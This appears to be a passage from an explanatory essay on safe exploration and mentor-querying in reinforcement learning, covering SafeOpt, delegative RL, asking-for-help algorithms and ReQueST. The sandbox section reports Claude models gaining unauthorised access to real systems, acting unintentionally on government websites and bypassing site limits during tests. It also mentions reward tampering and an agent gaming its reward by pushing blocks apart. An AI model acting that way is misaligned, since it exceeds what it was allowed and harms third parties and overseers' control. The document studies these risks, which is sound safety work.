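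With the correct value, L = 10, the carrier would never have gone beyond 60.5%. It would also have needed more than thirty trips to reach 60%, because its first step would have taken it only from 20% to 22.5%.

Sudden drops of this kind are common near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from a target by a constant a at every step. With a = 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. An engineer who measures only stable settings sees performance change gradually, but it changes abruptly where the settings become dangerous.

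### What happens when the assumption is wrong

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 and the best known of these methods, combines a Lipschitz bound with a further assumption about the shape of the unknown function. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every option an estimate μ and a measure of uncertainty σ. Its lower bound for each option is

μ − β × σ.

SafeOpt uses this bound in place of the measured value minus the error. Among the options it classifies as safe, it then tests the most uncertain one that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region.

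The safety case depends entirely on β. The model uses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two options are related, and the kernel defines a space of possible functions. Each function in this space has a norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more rapidly. If the true function is in the space and its norm is at most B, then setting β to B plus a term for noise makes the lower bounds valid for all options at all times with high probability.

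Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that nobody knows how to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. As far as they could find, every implementation had set β by rule of thumb, typically to 2 or 3, which voids the guarantee. They measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 tests per run. "Performance" is how far the final choice got from the safety threshold toward the best possible value, as a share of the total distance between them.

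| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz bound only | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

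The intended limit on violations was 1%. With B = 2.5 the average is within that limit, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer with one machine has only one function. If that function is the worst one, more than an eighth of runs break the safety rule. Raising B removes the violations but often prevents any exploration. Even with the correct value of B, nearly a third of runs never started.

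The last row of the table shows a method by Fiedler and colleagues that uses only the Lipschitz bound and a limit on the noise to decide what is safe, as the carrier did on the bridge. The Gaussian process still chooses among the safe options, but its errors can no longer cause a violation. The zeros in this row follow from a proof, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%. The experiment therefore shows that the method explores well when L is right, but not how often an engineer would get L right.

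The agent can't safely estimate L, the limit on the rate of change, as it goes along, because the tests it would need already have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They think practitioners can judge such a limit case by case, which is an advantage over a norm that few engineers could interpret. But if the simulation leaves out the weak girder, the safety rule won't account for it.

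Practitioners still use rules of thumb despite this criticism. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies with real hardware and found that most practical applications of safe exploration still fix β at a constant. They add that exploration with a constant β may still be usefully cautious, although at least one team reported safety violations from wrong Gaussian process settings. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that fixing β by hand undermines the guarantees in practice.

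Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues try to learn B from the data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, and sets B high enough to exceed the norms of nearly all of them. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low in two cases, well within the error rate they had allowed. In another example, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt broke the safety rule with B = 1 and failed to find the best option in time with B = 25. Their algorithm found the best option without breaking the rule. They also used it to tune the controller of a real inverted pendulum in 30 trials without a violation.

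The method replaces a guess about B with an assumption that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from. They built the 200 test functions in much the same way as the algorithm builds its random ones, so the two failures in 200 confirm the statistics without testing the assumption. If the random functions are all smooth, a thousand of them can fit the carrier's three measurements even though none includes a failing girder.

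The latest version (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*) lets the designer choose the distribution of functions directly. These functions can contain sudden jumps, so a designer who suspects a weak girder can include a jump to represent it. This algorithm also tuned a real pendulum in 20 trials without a violation. As Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge, its guarantee depends on the choice of distribution, so it doesn't protect against a jump that nobody thought to include.

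### Safe regions that the agent can't reach

Even if every assumption is right, safe exploration leaves some places unexplored. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that its algorithm eventually covers, to within a chosen accuracy, the whole region it can reach from its starting point by safe steps. It also proves that the algorithm never goes further than it could have gone with perfect measurements, so safe options beyond a dangerous gap remain unknown.

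For example, suppose the bridge shakes dangerously when a van crosses it at 40 to 50 km/h but is steady at 60. A carrier that starts at 20 km/h and works its way up will stop just below 40, however many trips it makes. It can go on believing that 60 km/h is deadly, and none of its trips will give it evidence otherwise. A second starting point at 60 km/h would solve the problem, but somebody else would have to establish that this speed is safe.

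There is no proof that the Lipschitz-only method covers the region it can reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they saw no such cases in their experiments.

Safe exploration also depends on a measurable warning. If the losses in World B come from rockfalls that strike one trip in 1,000 regardless of load or speed, a sensor has no shrinking margin to detect, and the carrier has to go back to counting trips.

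### Simulators, sandboxes and live tests

A designer can also make the mistakes harmless. In a simulator, the carrier could drive the untried route three million times and use only computing time. It could even start on the far side of the dangerous gap.

But if the simulator's builder used the carrier's own models, which assume that the untried route can't cause an irreversible loss, three million safe simulated trips are no evidence that the assumption is true. A simulator adds information if it draws on something outside the carrier's record, such as the strength of the steel in the bridge or accident reports from similar roads.

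More simulated trips can't make up for doubts about the simulator. Suppose the carrier's owner thinks it equally likely that the untried route is perfectly safe or that each trip carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of irreversible loss. The owner also thinks there is a 90% chance that the simulator includes the risk if it exists. After a million simulated trips without a loss, the owner's probability that the risk exists falls from 50% to about 9%. Further simulation can't lower it, because the risk may be real and missing from the simulator. Without the simulator, completing 3,000 real trips without a loss would lower the probability from 50% to about 5%, but if the risk is real, the carrier has only a 5% chance of completing them.

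Simulators can also provide the safe starting policy that real-world exploration requires. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues imitated this by training policies in six simulated tasks and then changing the tasks, for instance by adding wind to a moon landing, which left the policies safe but no longer optimal. Their algorithm improved the policies in all six tasks without breaking the safety rule, while SafeOpt with too low a value of B often broke it, sometimes by crashing the lander. In a real transfer, however, nobody can be sure beforehand that the starting policy is still safe.

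Developers of AI agents often use a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent can run real software without affecting anything outside. Using real software removes some of the simulator's errors, but developers are still assuming that the sandbox is isolated, and they may be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

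Some tests deliberately use the live internet, where their consequences may fall on other people. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic assessed the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

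*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects the owners of real websites from those tests. But the evaluations must now rely on copies or simulations of the web, where a form submitted by mistake reaches nobody and a model may meet only the situations that the builders thought to include.

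## Asking a human instead of trying

A carrier that can't safely test the untried route could ask somebody who knows it. A mentor is a human or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose or recommend an action. Mentors may know things missing from the agent's record, such as the age of a bridge, and can share them without anybody making 3,000 trips. But an agent that asks about everything is useless, so it needs a rule for when to ask. Researchers have proposed several rules, which also differ in what the agent learns from the answer and who takes the risk.

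| The agent asks when | The answer reveals | Who takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| the mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case | the mentor's action and its result | the mentor, who acts |
| some hypothesis implies that a safe advisor would never take the action | the advisor's action and its result | the advisor, who acts |
| the situation is unlike earlier ones it asked about | the action the mentor would take | the agent, on the mentor's advice |
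| rating an imagined event would be informative | how good or bad the human finds it | whoever collected the data behind the simulation |

### Asking when the mentor might do better

Cohen and Hutter gave their pessimistic agent a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to the probabilities it currently gives them. It then works out three numbers:

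- X is the value of letting that mentor act from now on in that world.
- Y is the agent's own worst-case value, meaning the best worst case that any policy has over its uncertainty set.
- Z is random noise that is always positive, for example a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 2.

The agent asks the mentor for help when X > Y + Z or when Y = 0. The mentor then acts in its place, and the agent sees both the action and the result. Values run from 0 to 1, so with this noise the agent asks 15% of the time when the apparent advantage is 0.3.

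Suppose the untried route's success rate ranges from 20% to 95% across the carrier's models. The carrier's worst-case value is 0.6, from the known route. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the untried route succeeds 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that it succeeds less than 60% of the time. It also thinks there is a 50% chance that the mentor would always take the untried route. The chance that the carrier asks the mentor on any given day is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.75%, which is about one question every 133 days. If the mentor takes the untried route and succeeds, the carrier becomes more optimistic about that route and asks more often.

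When Y = 0, every option might end in total loss, so the max-min rule can't rank them. The agent then asks a human instead of picking one arbitrarily.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the long-run value of the agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. The main idea is that the agent keeps asking for as long as some plausible pair of a world-model and a mentor-model predicts more value than the agent is getting. Each time it asks, it sees what the mentor does and what follows. Either these observations make the pair implausible, or all the leading models come to predict that the mentor's way is better, and the pessimistic agent adopts it. Because the mentor's advantage disappears, the probability of asking shrinks to zero.

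The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the theorems don't bound how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter note that nobody has found finite performance bounds for environments this general, and that traps rule out regret bounds.

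Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes such an event, so if it happens at all, the mentor's action causes it. The probability that the agent breaks this rule is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where β is the share of belief that the agent's set of models must cover, w is the prior probability of the true environment, and c is the prior weight, relative to the truth, of the rival model that predicts zero reward after the event. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.1, keeping this probability below 1% requires β to be 99.9999%. An initial period in which the mentor makes every decision can help, because it lets the agent learn before it has to act. If that raises the probability of the true environment to 0.5, a β of 99.95% is enough.

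The agent therefore probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. In World B, a mentor who avoids the untried route because they know about the danger protects the carrier too. If the mentor doesn't know, they may drive there, and the carrier then loses this protection because the agent has a precedent for taking that route.

### Why the carrier never asks

In all of the original carrier's models, the known route is better, so no policy is worth more than 0.6. X is therefore at most 0.6, whatever the carrier believes about its mentor. Y is exactly 0.6 and Z is positive, so X can never exceed Y + Z. Y also isn't zero, so the carrier never asks its mentor.

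In World A, the mentor may have driven the untried route for years and succeeded 90% of the time. Even if the carrier knew the mentor would take that route, it would conclude that the mentor was making a mistake.

This calculation doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's theorems, which assume that the true environment is in the agent's class of models. Neither World A nor World B is in the carrier's class. The class does include the world where the untried route is safe and succeeds on 35% of days, and there the carrier loses nothing by not asking. Cohen and Hutter's class of all computable environments would include World A. But a practical version needs a smaller class, and if that class leaves out the true environment, the rule for asking can fail along with the rest of the agent's reasoning.

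### Handing the decision to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes much stronger assumptions about the human and so gets stronger guarantees. The agent can either act or delegate. If it delegates, the human advisor chooses the action, and the agent observes the choice and the next state.

Kosoy starts with two environments, and no agent can be sure of doing well in both without help. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, so every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of them.

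The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best value achievable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with more than some minimum probability ε. It can otherwise perform poorly. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor that chooses at random qualifies, so an agent that always delegated might learn nothing useful.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent divides time into intervals, and in each one:

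1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

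Suppose the carrier considers World A and World B equally likely. In World A, its advisor would choose between the routes by coin toss, and in World B the advisor would never take the untried route. When the carrier draws World A, it wants to take the untried route, but it delegates because the advisor would never take that route in World B.

If the advisor takes the untried route even once, World B is ruled out and the carrier can take that route itself. If the advisor takes the known route seven times in a row, the probability of World A falls below 1%. With a 1% threshold, the carrier then discards World A and stays on the known route. In World B, the carrier learns this without anyone making a dangerous trip, whereas a direct test would take about 3,000 of them.

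The carrier can draw this conclusion only because both hypotheses assume that the advisor knows about any danger. If the route is dangerous but the advisor doesn't know and chooses by coin toss, neither hypothesis is true, and the carrier mistakes the advisor's first trip there for proof of safety. Even when one of the hypotheses is true, the carrier can permanently discard it through bad luck. In World A, this happens if the advisor picks the known route seven times in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance.

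If the agent's horizon (how far ahead it looks) becomes 10,000 times as long, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows about tenfold, while the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth. This regret is relative to the best possible policy, not just the advisor's. But with ten times as many hypotheses, the bounds are more than thirty times as large. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance, and the analysis covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

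*New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that Kosoy's models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It also mentions two extensions that aren't in Kosoy's paper. One prevents tampering with the agent's rewards or advice, under certain assumptions. The other lets the agent limit catastrophes that the advisor couldn't handle alone.

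The original carrier wouldn't delegate either. The known route is best under all the carrier's models, and if the advisor might take that route under each of them, the carrier always considers it safe. Delegation protects an agent from dangers that its hypotheses already include, but it doesn't add new hypotheses.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also ask because a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Judging this doesn't require a model of the world, so a false model can't stop the agent from asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a version of this approach in which the only goal is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

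At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's.

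Their first theorem is that, for any algorithm whose rate of asking shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This means that in some environments the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. If there are many more sections than questions the agent can ask, it has to guess in most of them.

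Suppose a run has 100 million steps divided into a million sections, and the agent asks 100,000 questions. That leaves at least 900,000 sections without a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 45 million wrong actions. With a typical choice of the paper's constants, each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 4 million. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

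The example works because the mentor's policy follows no pattern that the agent could learn. Real mentors usually follow some pattern. For example, a mentor might take the untried route whenever the van is less than a certain percentage full. After a few answers, the agent can narrow down that threshold and predict what the mentor would do in most other cases.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the rate of asking can shrink to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. They measure simplicity in one of two ways:

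- The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of situations for which it contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. For load thresholds it is 1, because no threshold rule refuses a light load and accepts a heavier one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated.
- The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure for situations that an adversary chooses one at a time. For thresholds on a continuous scale it is infinite, because the adversary can keep picking loads in the middle of whatever range is still uncertain.

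The algorithm keeps a score for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor some questions at random to keep the scores up to date. In each new situation, it picks a policy, favouring those with high scores. If the mentor has recommended that policy's proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation before, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The scores keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how much harm each one does.

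### What counts as similar

The similarity check relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the agent does what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the result is therefore almost as safe as if the mentor had answered in the current situation. The agent doesn't need to know L, because L affects only the size of the guarantee. It also doesn't need a correct model of the world, but it does need a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

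This can go wrong on the bridge with the failing girder. Suppose the mentor approves a crossing with the van 55% full, and the carrier now wants to cross at 65%. If the carrier measures similarity by load alone and treats a ten-point difference as small, it crosses without asking, even though the mentor, who knows about the girder, would have said no.

The follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), discusses a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that 3 mm and 3.1 mm would count as dissimilar in a better description of the spots. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it must be able to measure distances as if it did. They acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody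 has built.

The similarity rule does get the original carrier to ask. On the first day, the carrier has no earlier answers to support any action, so it consults its mentor whatever its models predict. In World A, a mentor who knows the roads recommends the untried route. The carrier needs only that answer, even though it doesn't reveal the 90% success rate.

### Getting reward as well as safety

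An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. The 2025 paper therefore adds rewards, and it studies environments where some steps are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. It compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when they start from the same place and act separately. If the mentor's first step leads to a permanently good state and the agent's leads to a permanently bad one, the difference, called the agent's regret, grows at every later step. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee is more lenient because it compares the two policies from the agent's current position, even if the agent is already in a trap.

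The proof has three parts:

1. Take a learning method that needs an answer at every step, and ask at random times instead. The method then runs only on the steps with answers.
2. Add the similarity check, which makes the method safe in the sense of the 2024 paper.
3. Show that any method with this kind of safety also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The safety guarantee leads to high reward here, even though avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment generally doesn't. The agent never observes its chances of catastrophe, so its behavior doesn't depend on how they are defined, and the guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. The proof defines these chances to represent the chances of moving to particular states. The agent therefore reaches much the same states as the mentor and collects about the same reward.

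The resulting bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps T, but sometimes only slightly. With n features describing each situation, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Features | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Increase in run length needed to cut the share tenfold |
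|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million times |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² times |

Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The agent has to ask about enough situations that every new one is close to one it has already asked about, and that number grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs too much computation.

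Kosoy's approach avoids this problem by assuming a finite number of states, and its agent can do better than its advisor. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent's performance approaches the mentor's, but their mentor doesn't have to be safe or ever choose the best action.

### Rating imagined behaviour

A human can also judge a dangerous action before anybody takes it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method for this called ReQueST, which works in three steps:

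1. The agent learns to predict what its actions lead to, using data that somebody has already collected. This gives it a simulator.
2. It uses the simulator to generate imagined sequences of events and asks a human to label each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats until the human is satisfied.
3. The agent goes to work in the real environment, using the simulator and the predicted labels to plan.

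The method generates four kinds of sequence for the human to label. The first kind is those where the networks' predictions differ most, because labels for these are likely to improve the networks. The second kind has the highest predicted reward, so the human can catch bad behaviour that the networks rate as good. The third has the lowest predicted reward, so that the training data include enough unsafe events. The fourth is as different as possible from anything the human has already labelled.

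In one experiment, an agent is tested in a place it never reaches in training. It has to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap, starting far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. Agents that asked only about places they had visited didn't learn to recognise any part of the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. ReQueST asked about imagined positions, including some inside the trap, and learned to recognise all the unsafe positions. Its agent never entered one. In these experiments, a program that always gave the right label stood in for the human.

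Reddy and colleagues can choose how realistic the imagined sequences are. The method maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ),

where J measures how useful it would be to ask about sequence τ, p is the probability that the simulator gives it, and λ sets the balance. If λ is zero, the human may see events that make no sense. If λ is very large, the sequences stay close to the data. The navigation task needed a low λ, while a car-racing game worked best with the highest. This choice matters for hidden errors, because "realistic" means likely according to the simulator. A high λ therefore keeps the questions near familiar places, where there is least left to discover.

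### What the 3D experiment needed

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a camera and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge. In the other, it had to avoid touching two red blocks because the distance between them determined its reward.

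Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Rating the imagined clips took another ten hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment, and dropped it to the minimum whenever the agent got too close to the edge or a block.

In the version with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Contractors caused all of ReQueST's falls in training by slipping while they explored. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. But it then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two and an agent moving at random averaged one. In the version with the blocks, only ReQueST learned the task. The standard agent mostly pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of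 the episode.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording of a fall or a collision from the data and repeated the procedure. The new agent was about as safe as the old one, although its simulator had been trained without any accidents. The contractors' low ratings near the edge were enough to keep it away.

This works only if there is a visible stage between safety and danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state turns into an unsafe one almost instantly. World B has the same problem if its losses come from rockfalls without warning.

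### When the simulator misleads the human

The human rates what the simulator shows, which may not be what would happen. If the red blocks weren't in view at the start of an episode, the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this by always starting the agent where it could see them. Apples also appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. More data would probably not have fixed these faults, because they remained after the improvement levelled off at about 100,000 recordings.

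The contractors had instructions to rate a clip zero whenever it was too blurry to understand. Zero was also the rating for an ordinary scene with no apple. A dangerous place that the simulator couldn't draw clearly might therefore get the same rating as a harmless one.

A clear picture can mislead more seriously. Suppose the carrier learns a simulator from a map and its own trips on the known route. The simulator produces a convincing video of a van crossing the bridge on the untried route, and the human rates the outcome as good. The rating is right for what the video shows, but the girder would fail under a real van. The human can correct the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are bad. To correct its beliefs about what leads to those outcomes, the human has to notice that the video is wrong, which a bridge inspector might do but a contractor who has never seen the bridge would not.

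ReQueST therefore still needs somebody to collect data from the unfamiliar places. A contractor's mistake in the arena harmed nobody, but drivers exploring a real road would be at risk. Reddy and colleagues point out that one simulator can serve many tasks, which shares the effort of collecting data among them, and that it could also learn from safe demonstrations and records of past accidents.

Rahtz and colleagues had hoped that designers could check an agent in the learned simulator before using it, but concluded that their simulator wasn't accurate enough. They had to choose some settings by watching how agents performed in the "real" arena, which they note wouldn't be possible in a real application.

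### Rewards that a supervisor doesn't always reveal

In the designs above, the human answers every question. But a real supervisor may be busy or asleep, and some results may be impossible for anyone to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues study agents that face this problem because a monitor shows them either the true reward or nothing. Such an agent may be able to influence the monitor, for instance by pressing a button that turns on a sensor, so it can plan how to get its rewards observed.

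Neither optimism nor pessimism alone works when some rewards can't be observed. An optimistic agent adds a bonus to rewards it has seldom seen, and the bonus shrinks as it sees them more often. If the agent can never observe a reward, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps trying the action forever. A pessimistic agent may avoid even actions whose rewards it could have observed with some effort.

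Kazemipour and colleagues combine the two. Their agent is pessimistic about unseen rewards when it acts to earn reward, but it alternates this with periods in which it only tries to observe those rewards. It settles for the worst-case assumption only after enough failed attempts. They prove that the agent comes close to the best worst-case policy after a limited number of steps, even if some rewards are never observable. It also learned faster than an earlier algorithm on more than four dozen test problems.

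The number of attempts needed depends on how confident the designer wants to be. If a supervisor answers one call in a thousand, an agent that gives up after a hundred calls has a 90% chance of getting no answer and treating the supervisor as permanently absent. The agent also has to actually take an action before anyone can show it the reward, so its search carries all the risks of probing.

### The mentor's time, risks and mistakes

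The main obstacle to asking a human about every unfamiliar situation may be the human's time. With ten features, the bound in the table allows about 534,000 questions in a million steps. At one minute each, they would take about 8,900 hours, or five years of full-time work. This is a worst-case bound, so a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theory doesn't guarantee that. ReQueST took far less human time, 170 hours, but only for a small arena with three apples. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous and report that some contractors had mild motion sickness.

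A mentor who acts for the agent may take over its risk. In World B, a mentor who knows nothing special about the untried route faces as much danger on each trip as the carrier would. Asking reduces the danger only if the mentor knows something the carrier doesn't.

A mentor's knowledge also comes from a limited record. Suppose the mentor in World A has only ever used the known route and fears the other one. The carrier asks on the first day, and the mentor recommends the known route. The carrier now has an expert's support for its false belief, but both have evidence only from the known route. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee still holds, because the carrier matches its mentor's 60% success rate. Kosoy's guarantee no longer applies, because the mentor never takes the best action.

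The opposite mistake, wrongly trusting the untried route, is more dangerous because an agent that follows the mentor's advice will have the same accidents the mentor would. Plaut and colleagues (2024) measure safety relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have very low regret and still cause a catastrophe. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

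It also matters whether the human acts or only watches. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. A driver who always takes the main road avoids the weak bridge without knowing about it, but might see no reason to object when a van approaches it. Designs that rely on human ratings or vetoes therefore need more from the human than designs that rely on human demonstrations. Rahtz and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that people can recognise unsafe states in tasks of current interest, but warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognise.

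An agent that asks less over time can miss new errors. Suppose the carrier's mentor correctly recommends the known route, and roadworks later make the other route better. Each morning looks the same, so the similarity check doesn't prompt a question. Only the random questions could reveal that the mentor's advice has changed, and the theory behind them assumes that the mentor's policy stays fixed. Kosoy's agent has the same problem if it has already discarded the hypothesis that the other route could improve.

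A designer could make the carrier ask at regular intervals, whatever its models predict. These forced questions have the same timing problem as forced probes, but the carrier could ask them more often, because each might take only a minute of the mentor's time instead of a risky trip. But a mentor who hadn't heard about the roadworks would give the same answer every time.
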